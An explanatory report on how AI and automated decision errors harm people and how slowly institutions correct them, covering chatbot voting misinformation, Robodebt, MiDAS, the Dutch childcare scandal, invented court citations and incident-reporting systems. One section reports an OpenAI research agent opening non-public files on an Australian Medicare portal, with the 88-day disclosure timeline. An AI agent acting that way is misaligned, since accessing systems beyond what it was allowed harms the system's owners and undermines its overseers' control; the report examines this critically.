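The formula for harm can also give a rough number of lost votes, but published figures cover only two of its inputs: how many people ask a chatbot how to vote, and how many of them get a misleading answer. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults said in October that they had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Of those, 40%, or 3.2% of all adults, had asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail.

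The table applies these inputs to a state with 2.5 million voters, about as many as voted in Arizona's 2022 election. The higher estimate uses a National Conference on Citizenship survey, in which 40% of Americans said they had used AI for election information. Even if that figure is too high for 2026, it is plausible for 2030.

| Input | Lower | Higher | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who ask a chatbot how to vote | 3.2% | 16% | Surveys |
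| Share who get a misleading answer | 5.9% | 12% | IFPG, ISD |
| Share who neither check it nor learn the truth in time | 50% | 50% | Assumed |
| Share of those who then fail to vote | 10% | 10% | Assumed |
| **Lost votes** | **about 240** | **2,400** | |

For the roughly 155 million people who voted in the 2024 presidential election, the same inputs give about 15,000 to 150,000 lost votes. Most voters are already registered and know when election day is, so 10% could be too high. But some people ask several questions, which gives a chatbot more chances to mislead them.

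The estimate also leaves out the people a chatbot helps. Of the 80,000 people in the lower case, about 75,000 get an answer that doesn't mislead them. If 1% of those 75,000 would otherwise have missed the vote, chatbots would add 750 votes and lose 240. Nobody has measured that share either, and some of these people would have found the same information with a search engine.

### When lost votes change the winner

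In 2022, Kris Mayes won the race for Arizona attorney general by 280 votes after a recount. A loss of 240 votes couldn't have changed the result even if every one of them had been for her. With 2,400 lost votes, the outcome depends on whose they were:

change in the margin = lost votes × (share for the winner − share for the loser)

If each of the 2,400 people was equally likely to support either candidate, the expected change in the margin is zero. Chance alone would typically shift it by about 50 votes, far less than the 280 needed to change the result. The same candidate would still win, even though 2,400 people had lost their votes. The result would be reversed only if at least 56% of them supported the candidate who would otherwise have won.

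That could happen if the error affects one party's voters more than the other's. American Democrats have voted by mail more often than Republicans in recent elections, so they would probably lose more votes if an AI gave the wrong deadline for mail ballots. If the 2,400 people favoured the candidate who would otherwise have won by 60% to 40%, her margin would shrink by 480 votes and she would lose the election. Errors that are more common in Spanish could also favour one side, depending on how Spanish speakers in that state vote.

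A shared fault could stop many more people from voting. Suppose half of the 400,000 people in the higher case use the same chatbot, and a faulty update makes it give all of them the wrong deadline. On the same assumptions, 10,000 would lose their vote. Election officials would probably notice within days, but people who had already missed the deadline might have no way to fix the problem. The worst plausible result is therefore that the wrong candidate wins a very close statewide race. One state could also decide the presidency, as Florida did in 2000, but that would require both an exceptionally close election and an error that affected one candidate's supporters more than the other's.

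### Disputed results

AI errors could also do harm by making people distrust an election result. Suppose a candidate loses by 280 votes, and journalists then discover that a popular chatbot had given the wrong registration deadline. Norden told Hendrix that almost every American vote now leaves a paper record, except in Louisiana. Officials can recount that paper, but a recount can't show how people who missed the deadline would have voted. The losing candidate could claim that the chatbot had decided the election, and nobody could prove otherwise, even if the lost votes would have split evenly.

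Other errors could feed such a dispute. A contaminated poll may lead a losing candidate's supporters to expect a win. IFPG found that all the chatbots it tested commonly cited betting sites when people asked who was winning, and a rich gambler can move the odds on those sites. Most voters expected the midterms to be well run, but Pew Research Center's *What’s your civic personality?* reports wide partisan differences over whether elections are secure against noncitizen voting and whether every eligible person will be able to vote.

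The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 followed false claims of fraud that spread without AI. If AI errors contributed to similar violence, it would be very hard to say how much. Chatbots may also make such violence less likely. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand, a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Chatbots firmly reject the familiar stories about rigged elections, so they could calm more disputes than they inflame.

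### The case that the danger is overstated

AI did not cause the disruption to elections around the world that people had predicted for 2024. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that traditional influences mattered far more than AI that year and that persuading large numbers of people is inherently difficult. The Munich Security Conference also judged the effect of AI disinformation in 2024 negligible, though it expected the risk to grow. After the midterms, the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* argued that AI disinformation had again not been a direct problem.

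Evidence from Britain supports this view. The government's AI Security Institute reports that about one in eight voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election, and that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. In the Netherlands, the centrist party D66 narrowly came first in the 2025 election, although chatbots tested by the data protection authority had rarely recommended it.

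These are good reasons to doubt that AI decides many elections. They apply less to wrong deadlines, because a false date can do harm without changing anyone's mind. Chatbot use has also grown, from a third of American adults in 2024 to about half in 2026.

Research published since the midterms still measures what chatbots tell people rather than how voters behaved. About a week after the vote, the Princeton researchers repeated their test with 167 people, this time asking whom they should have voted for. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election, and no longer cited Democracy Works in its voting advice. The new wording or the end of election safeguards may explain the change. By late November, apparently nobody had published an estimate of how many people had failed to vote because of a chatbot.

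A randomised trial would struggle to measure how much misleading chatbot answers reduce turnout. Ash, Galletta and Opocher have registered a trial of a chatbot that informs voters about what is on the ballot, and American researchers can check public records to see who voted. But on the lower estimate, misleading answers reduce turnout by only about 0.3 percentage points among people who ask how to vote. Researchers would need more than 400,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

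Researchers could more easily begin with people who missed a deadline. Election offices receive late registrations and late ballots, so researchers could ask those voters, and similar voters who were on time, where they had found the date. If 6% of the late group had relied on a chatbot and only 3% of the others had, chatbots would be a likely cause of some of the lost votes. The survey would miss anyone who never applied because a chatbot had wrongly told them it was too late.

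## How long do wrong automated decisions last in welfare, policing and courts?

Judges and public inquiries have reconstructed several automated errors in government in detail, whereas nobody has counted the votes lost because of chatbots. These reconstructions show when each error began, who warned about it and when somebody stopped it, so they are the best evidence on how long such errors last.

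The three largest cases are old, and none involved modern AI. Australia's Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, Michigan's MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules, and the Dutch tax office combined a harsh law with a statistical model that scored applications for risk. They still matter because how long an error lasts depends largely on whether anyone checks the output, whether the victim can object and whether officials listen. Anyone with a calculator could show what was wrong with Robodebt, but a language model's explanation of how it reached an answer may be unreliable, so its errors may be harder to correct in that respect.

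### Robodebt

Australians on welfare reported their income every fortnight, and extra earnings in one fortnight reduced their benefit only for that fortnight. From July 2015, a government program divided the tax office's figure for a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported, the program calculated a debt.

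Suppose a student earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. The program averages her A$13,000 over the whole year, which gives A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150, the program calculates that she received A$175 too much each fortnight and bills her for A$2,275, although she owes nothing.

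The department first asked people to explain the difference. If they couldn't, the program used the average and issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that some debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year. People might need payslips from an employer that had closed years before. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, but in 2016 the program was sending about that many letters a week.

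The government demanded A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Two mothers told the royal commission that their sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands.

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That month, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato had no legal basis.

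If people had received these debts at a steady rate, stopping the scheme at the end of 2016 would have spared about 280,000 of them. The true number is probably higher, because the scheme started slowly. In 2020, the government cancelled the debts and agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

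### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The program compared claims with employers' records. If they didn't seem to match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the program recorded a finding of fraud, as a federal appeals court explained in 2019. It also spread some workers' earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did.

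The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so someone who had received $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. The state then took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Some people went bankrupt, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*.

Michigan Public (2022) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. When the agency rechecked its decisions, it found that 85% of the fraud findings MiDAS made alone were wrong. Even with some staff involvement, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so these figures don't show how many errors the staff prevented.

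Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that August. It repaid the money it had taken but fought claims for damages until 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after the first false findings. The settlement covered only about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The court had excluded anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

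### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch law turned small mistakes into large debts. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a mother had received €10,000 in benefit and couldn't prove she had paid the last €300 of her share, the tax office could demand the whole €10,000 back. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, calls this the "all or nothing" approach.

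From 2012, an error on a form could also be enough for officials to treat parents as fraudsters, and dual nationality was a reason for suspicion, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). The tax office acted against whole groups of parents, accepting the risk that some were innocent, and refused payment plans to those it accused of malice or gross negligence.

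A model trained on earlier applications helped choose which parents to check, with nationality as one of its inputs. Parliament excluded risk profiles from the inquiry, so the report can't show how much of the harm came from the model. Demanding €10,000 over a missing €300 would have been unfair even if the model had been perfect.

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, tens of thousands of parents had to repay money they didn't owe. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The debts may not have caused every removal.

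Dutch ministry officials warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who hadn't understood the childcare benefit rules. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017, but the government treated the affair as an isolated case. The highest administrative court upheld the "all or nothing" approach to repayment until October 2019. The government promised families at least €30,000 each, then resigned in January 2021. Three years later, many families were still waiting for effective compensation, Dutch News reported in *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

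### False matches

Officials can repeat false claims produced by generative AI. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised a safety group in Birmingham on whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa. The force wrote in its report of 24 October that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United in November 2023. That match never took place, and the claim came from Microsoft Copilot.

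The false match can't have caused the original ban, because the safety group had already made that decision on 16 October. But the group meant to reconsider the ban using the new report. AI had also supplied some of the questionable claims in a 10 October police letter about Maccabi fans in Amsterdam, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) listed eight inaccuracies in the October report and traced only one, the West Ham match, to AI. Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, concluded that officers had shown confirmation bias. Copilot seems to have given them more support for a view they already held.

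Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs on 1 December that the false match hadn't come from an AI search, and on 6 January that his force didn't use AI. He corrected this on 12 January. Staff hadn't told him about Copilot, although others in the force knew by 6 January. He retired that week. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating him and four others, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches.

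A false match can also put an innocent person in jail. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after face recognition software matched his old driving licence photo to a blurry image from a shop's camera. A security contractor picked Williams out of a set of photographs, but she hadn't seen the theft and was relying on the same footage, so her choice added little independent evidence. Williams spent 30 hours in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case after two weeks, and the city settled with him in 2024.

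By January 2025, The Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition matches. That figure is old, and it is probably far too low because police don't always tell suspects that they used the software.

### Invented court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner) reported 712 entries in December 2025. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Most of the American entries involve people representing themselves, but 587 involve lawyers. The list doesn't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI. It also includes some decisions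 in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

Legal research tools reduce falsehoods but don't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which tools that look up real documents before answering still produced falsehoods 17% to 33% of the time.

Opposing lawyers can catch an invented case quickly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known American example, the airline's lawyers reported within two weeks that they couldn't find several of the cases cited against them. But the client may suffer even when the court catches the error. In a New York trademark dispute, 14 of the 60 cases in a brief from June 2025 didn't exist. The judge warned the defendant's lawyer, but he kept filing false citations, and in February 2026 she entered judgment against his client, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

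Judges can miss these errors too. A trial judge in Georgia signed an order, drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on invented cases. The order stood until a woman who was challenging her divorce appealed and a higher court threw it out in June 2025.

### Time to correction

| Case | People affected | Harm began | First documented warning | Stopped or corrected | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
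| Robodebt | About 433,000 | July 2015 | 2014 | November 2019 | More than 4 years |
| MiDAS | About 40,000 | October 2013 | April 2015 or earlier | August 2015 | Nearly 2 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tens of thousands | 2012 or earlier | August 2013 | October 2019 | At least 7 years |
| Arrest of Robert Williams | 1 | January 2020 | During questioning | January 2020 | 2 weeks |
| New York trademark case | 1 client | June 2025 | Summer 2025 | February 2026 | About 8 months |
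| West Midlands Police | One club's fans | October 2025 | By 1 December 2025 | January 2026 | About 3 months |

The last column measures the time taken to stop or acknowledge the error, not to remedy its effects. For example, the match in Birmingham went ahead without Maccabi's fans two months before the chief constable's correction.

### Why correction took years

Most victims of the welfare errors had little money, and a lawyer might cost more than the debt. Each victim saw only their own letter, so they might assume the mistake was theirs. Some people couldn't answer Robodebt letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

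All three governments also made people prove that they had done nothing wrong. This hurts victims and hides errors from managers. Suppose an office sends out 1,000 false debts, 100 people appeal and 80 of them win. The office has reversed only 8% of its debts, and a manager could take that to mean the other 92% are sound.

Ruling in favour of the few who complained could even keep the system running. Australian tribunal members repeatedly ruled against income averaging, but each decision applied only to the person who had appealed. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions and the department didn't appeal them, so for years no higher court ruled on the method.

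Automation bias may explain why some officials trusted the output at first, but it can't explain why they carried on after explicit warnings. The Australian government had budgeted for more than A$1 billion in savings from Robodebt. In the Netherlands, the parliamentary inquiry found that officials feared bad publicity and the cost of compensation, and that several ministries shared responsibility. Courts had also upheld the tax office's practices for years, which made it easier to believe that the parents were at fault.

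### Are recent errors really exposed faster?

The recent errors in the table came to light much sooner than the welfare errors, probably partly because journalists, judges and opposing lawyers now know that AI invents things. But they were also easier to check. Anyone can look up a football match or a court case in a few minutes, and an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to do so. To expose a false debt, someone has to find the payslips, understand the calculation and persuade an office that is reluctant to give up the money.

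Any list of recent errors also leaves out those that nobody has found yet. Suppose 100 errors begin every year, and half are found and corrected after three months and half after five years. In late 2026, a list of errors that began in 2015 would include all 100, with an average time to correction of about 2.6 years. A list of errors that began in mid-2025 would include only the 50 corrected after three months, so correction would appear to have become about ten times faster even though nothing had changed.

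Some long-lasting errors have already come to light. The American record of the school in Minab had been wrong for about nine years when the missile strike brought the error to public attention.

Benefits offices could measure the trend in how long wrong decisions last by auditing a random sample of each year's automated decisions and comparing the share of errors that staff had corrected within one year and within five years. For decisions made in 2026, the five-year figure won't be available until the end of 2031.

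## Do institutions learn from AI failures fast enough?

Robodebt ran for more than four years, although government lawyers had questioned its legality before it began. To learn from a failure, an institution has to notice it, recover from it and fix its cause, and it may do one without the others. Airlines and their regulators have worked on all three for decades, so aviation is a useful standard for AI, although the industry has also sometimes failed to learn.

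### How aviation collects mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines incident that October had foreshadowed the crash, but United shared the warning only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union insisted that reports go to somebody other than the regulator. NASA, which can't punish pilots, began collecting them in 1976.

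Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and flies too low. She sends NASA an account, which two analysts read within five working days. They may phone her for details. Then they remove everything that identifies her, send back the strip of the form with her name on it as proof that she reported, and destroy the original. If the report describes a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days, and she has had no other violation in five years. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

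NASA received more than two million aviation safety reports between 1976 and the end of 2023, including 106,087 in 2023 alone. Over the whole period it sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. Airlines and other operators run 767 reporting programmes of their own, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*.

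In August 2026, ECRI said that no central, health-specific system tracks how often AI tools produce wrong or misleading outputs, or how often these reach patients. ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has taken confidential reports of faults in medical devices since 1972. ECRI extended it to cover AI errors, including those that staff catch in time. It investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

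A central reporting network like ECRI's can reveal patterns that no single hospital could detect. Suppose a faulty update causes 100 wrong outputs a week across 700 hospitals. Each hospital gets one about every seven weeks, and its staff may dismiss it as a fluke. If staff notice a tenth of the errors and report half of those, ECRI receives five similar reports a week and could spot the fault within two weeks. But it would receive no reports of failures that staff don't notice, so hospitals would still need audits.

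Reports also need enough detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents lack the activity logs and system details that investigators need to find a cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that even good records don't produce learning by themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal for EU rules on AI to follow aviation in separating reports from liability and giving investigations to an independent body. Without these measures, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

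Political campaigns and militaries are further behind than medicine in learning from AI failures. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot has no obvious place to report it, and the chatbot's maker can see the conversation but not that the person lost their vote. An officer who doubts that a target is legitimate usually has to report this to the same chain of command that wants to strike it.

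### Eighty-eight days in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Government documents show how long each step of the response took.

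The intrusion happened on 19 June, Australian time. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but didn't email Services Australia, the affected agency, until 10 September. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). Staff saw it the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on 19 September.

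| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the intrusion | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells the agency | At least 29 |
| The agency confirms the problem and closes the portal | 5 |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A better inbox could have saved a few days at most, while a legal duty to report within three days would have saved at least 26. But most of the delay came before anybody noticed, and only better monitoring could have shortened that part.

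The 88-day delay did little damage to a statistics portal. If a chatbot had started giving voters the wrong registration deadline at the beginning of September, the same delay would have lasted until after the November election.

### Working without the system

Bernardi and colleagues recommend backup systems and drills so that essential services can continue after a failure. Evidence from hospitals suggests that having a plan isn't enough. In 2018, Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 safety reports from times when hospitals had lost their electronic records. In 46% of them, staff hadn't followed the backup procedures or there were none. Paper also doesn't replace everything a computer does. Hannah Neprash and colleagues estimated that about three in 100 older American hospital patients normally die in the hospital, compared with about four in 100 during a ransomware attack.

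Preparation can help, though. In a 2013 study, 17 operating-room teams handled simulated emergencies such as cardiac arrest. They missed 23% of critical steps when working from memory and 6% with a checklist. The study tested rare emergencies rather than the loss of an AI tool, but both require people to do something they seldom practise.

Hospital drills should also test whether doctors notice that a program has gone wrong, as well as whether they can work without it. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. The pilots could still control the plane by hand, but had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

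Spare staff matter most when the work can't wait. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. If a clinic cut its radiologists' hours by the same amount, the radiologists could do only 56% of the work without the program. A five-day outage would then leave a backlog of 2.2 days' normal work. That delay is usually acceptable for routine mammograms but not for scans of suspected strokes.

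Switching to a backup is easier in elections, because officials can give out the deadline on paper and by phone. An army can often strike fewer targets until it has checked its data, and a benefits office can keep paying people while it investigates, provided its own systems still work. The Australian National Audit Office reported that 82% of the government bodies it covered said they had a plan for responding to cyber incidents. Yet according to a summary by CyberMaterial, its audit found that the arrangements at Services Australia, the agency later involved in the Medicare case, were only "partly effective", with weak plans for continuity and recovery.

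### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, which doesn't cover military AI, sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as deciding who receives public benefits. Providers will have to test accuracy, keep logs and let a person oversee the system. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules. Until then, the Act won't guarantee that investigators have the logs they need to trace a wrong benefit decision.

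American law relies heavily on doctors to check the advice they get from software. A 2016 statute exempts some software that advises doctors from the FDA's rules on medical devices, provided the doctor can independently review the reasons for the advice. Programs that read scans don't qualify. In January 2026, the FDA said it would also not enforce those rules against some programs that recommend a single option where only one is medically appropriate. A developer can meet the statute's review condition by explaining the advice, but in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to help clinicians catch a biased model's errors.

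The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Minab strike could meet that standard because people approved the target. Another 2023 policy told commands to reduce civilian harm, but it didn't prevent Hegseth's cuts to the specialists who did this work. Khlaaf and West warn that weak military standards can spread to civilian systems because engineers use them as precedents.

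More than half of American states have passed laws on AI deepfakes in elections. These laws mostly concern deception, and laws against giving voters false information usually require intent. A company whose chatbot mistakenly gives voters the wrong deadline therefore often breaks neither kind of law.

### Who pays for the mistake

The threat of damages can make companies careful even where no regulator checks their products. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable if a defect kills or injures someone. The victim doesn't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect if the technical evidence is too complex. But the directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, and it excludes purely financial losses such as a wrongly stopped benefit.

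In the United States, whether people harmed by unreliable AI can win compensation depends largely on state law, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. Families of people killed in a military strike have even less chance of compensation, because the law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes wartime combat.

Insurers could encourage caution by charging careless customers more. In the 19th century, American boiler insurers inspected the boilers they covered, and an AI insurer could similarly demand an audit. Some insurers have chosen to exclude AI instead. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion.

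Insurers are cautious partly because one fault can affect many customers. Insurance works best when only a few customers have losses at the same time. If one faulty model leads to 10,000 claims of $100,000 each, insurers owe $1 billion at once, and many of their other customers may use the same model. Excluding AI mistakes from coverage gives a clinic more reason to check its program, since the clinic would have to pay for any mistake itself. But if a fatal mistake happens anyway, the clinic may not have enough money to compensate the patient's family.

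### Does a disaster bring reform?

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Officials changed the helicopter routes within weeks. About a year later, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, published a nearly 400-page report with 50 recommendations. The board can't force anyone to follow them (WTOP News, *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC*, 2026).

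Even a visible disaster with an independent investigation had produced only partial reform by September 2026. That month, the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's 33 safety responses unacceptable, according to Ryan's *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’* (2026). The FAA still hadn't committed to requiring equipment that, in simulations, could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact.

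When people dispute the blame, reform can come too late to prevent a second disaster. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after its software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing pointed to maintenance and the pilots' actions. An FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the planes kept flying. Less than five months after the first crash, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the MAX, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules for approving aircraft.

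The dispute over Minab resembles the one after the first 737 MAX crash, but no American body as independent as the NTSB has published an investigation of Minab. Reforms can also fade, as the civilian-harm reviews introduced after the Kabul strike had before Minab.

In 2024, an Australian Senate committee called for a dedicated AI law (TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*). In August 2025, a report based on the views of 64 experts warned that no regulator was addressing the risks of general-purpose AI (EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, 2025). The government nevertheless dropped its proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI that December (IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*).

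The Medicare incident changed the Australian government's position. On 10 November 2026, less than seven weeks after the incident became public, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory reporting and a new regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told parliament they would welcome a reporting law, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties, much as pilots do (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

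A foreign company's admission of fault probably helped, because the government could act without accepting much of the blame. In Robodebt, it had to admit that its own scheme was unlawful. The government also doesn't plan to introduce the reform bill until 2027. The announcement focused on cyber incidents and AI systems that behave in ways their makers didn't intend, so the new rules may not cover a program that simply misses a tumour.

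### When small failures help

Small failures can reveal a danger before it kills anybody. Between 2021 and the Washington collision, airliners and helicopters had 15,200 separation incidents near the airport, including 85 close calls, according to Malay Mail's *US safety board* (2026). If each close call had a 1% chance of ending in a collision, the chance of at least one collision was 57%.

But investigators concluded that controllers had probably become desensitised to the close calls. Staff who raised concerns could not get them acted on, and some said managers discouraged reports that made the facility "look bad" (The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*). Limited data sharing made the danger harder to see, and the FAA lacked even a simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*.

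In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people rated a manager whose project had escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose project had gone well. People also tend to fix the immediate problem and move on. The nurses Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson observed in nine hospitals usually worked around a failure so that the patient got care, but rarely tried to remove its cause.

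A radiologist who spots a tumour that an AI program missed protects one patient, but if she doesn't report the error, the program may miss the same kind of tumour in others. Small failures make an institution stronger only if people can report them safely and somebody with the power to change the system acts on the reports. It helps to decide in advance when that person must act. For instance, a hospital could agree to suspend a program after three confirmed missed strokes in a month, so that staff don't have to debate the threshold after the errors occur.

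Good records also partly address Christiano's worry that institutions that fix small failures may never get a medium-sized warning. A hospital that counts the AI errors its doctors catch can see the danger growing before patients are harmed. But records can't help it find a fault that hasn't yet caused an error, such as a shared update that fails only once. And a failure that looks small to an institution may be ruinous for its victim, as many of the false welfare debts were.

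### Signs of rising or falling resilience

The number of reports is a poor measure by itself. Reports to NASA rose from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 a month in 2023, even though airline travel became much safer over that period. More reports can mean more mistakes, more flights or less fear of punishment. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based only on such counts. Independent audits can help tell these explanations apart.

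| Indicator | Resilience is rising if | Resilience is falling if |
|---|---|---|
| Error reports | Staff report more harmless errors while audits find fewer harmful ones | Reports fall while audits find as many errors as before |
| Delay | Companies notice errors sooner and tell the people affected sooner | Victims or journalists usually find the errors first |
| Outage drills | Staff stay accurate and fast enough without AI | Staff do worse each year, or managers cancel the drills |
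| Repeat errors | Other users fix a fault after the first public report | The same fault keeps harming people elsewhere |
| Oversight | The number of trained reviewers keeps pace with AI-assisted decisions | Managers cut reviewers while decisions increase |

Before Minab, US Central Command was getting worse on the last measure, because its civilian-harm team shrank while Maven sped up target preparation.
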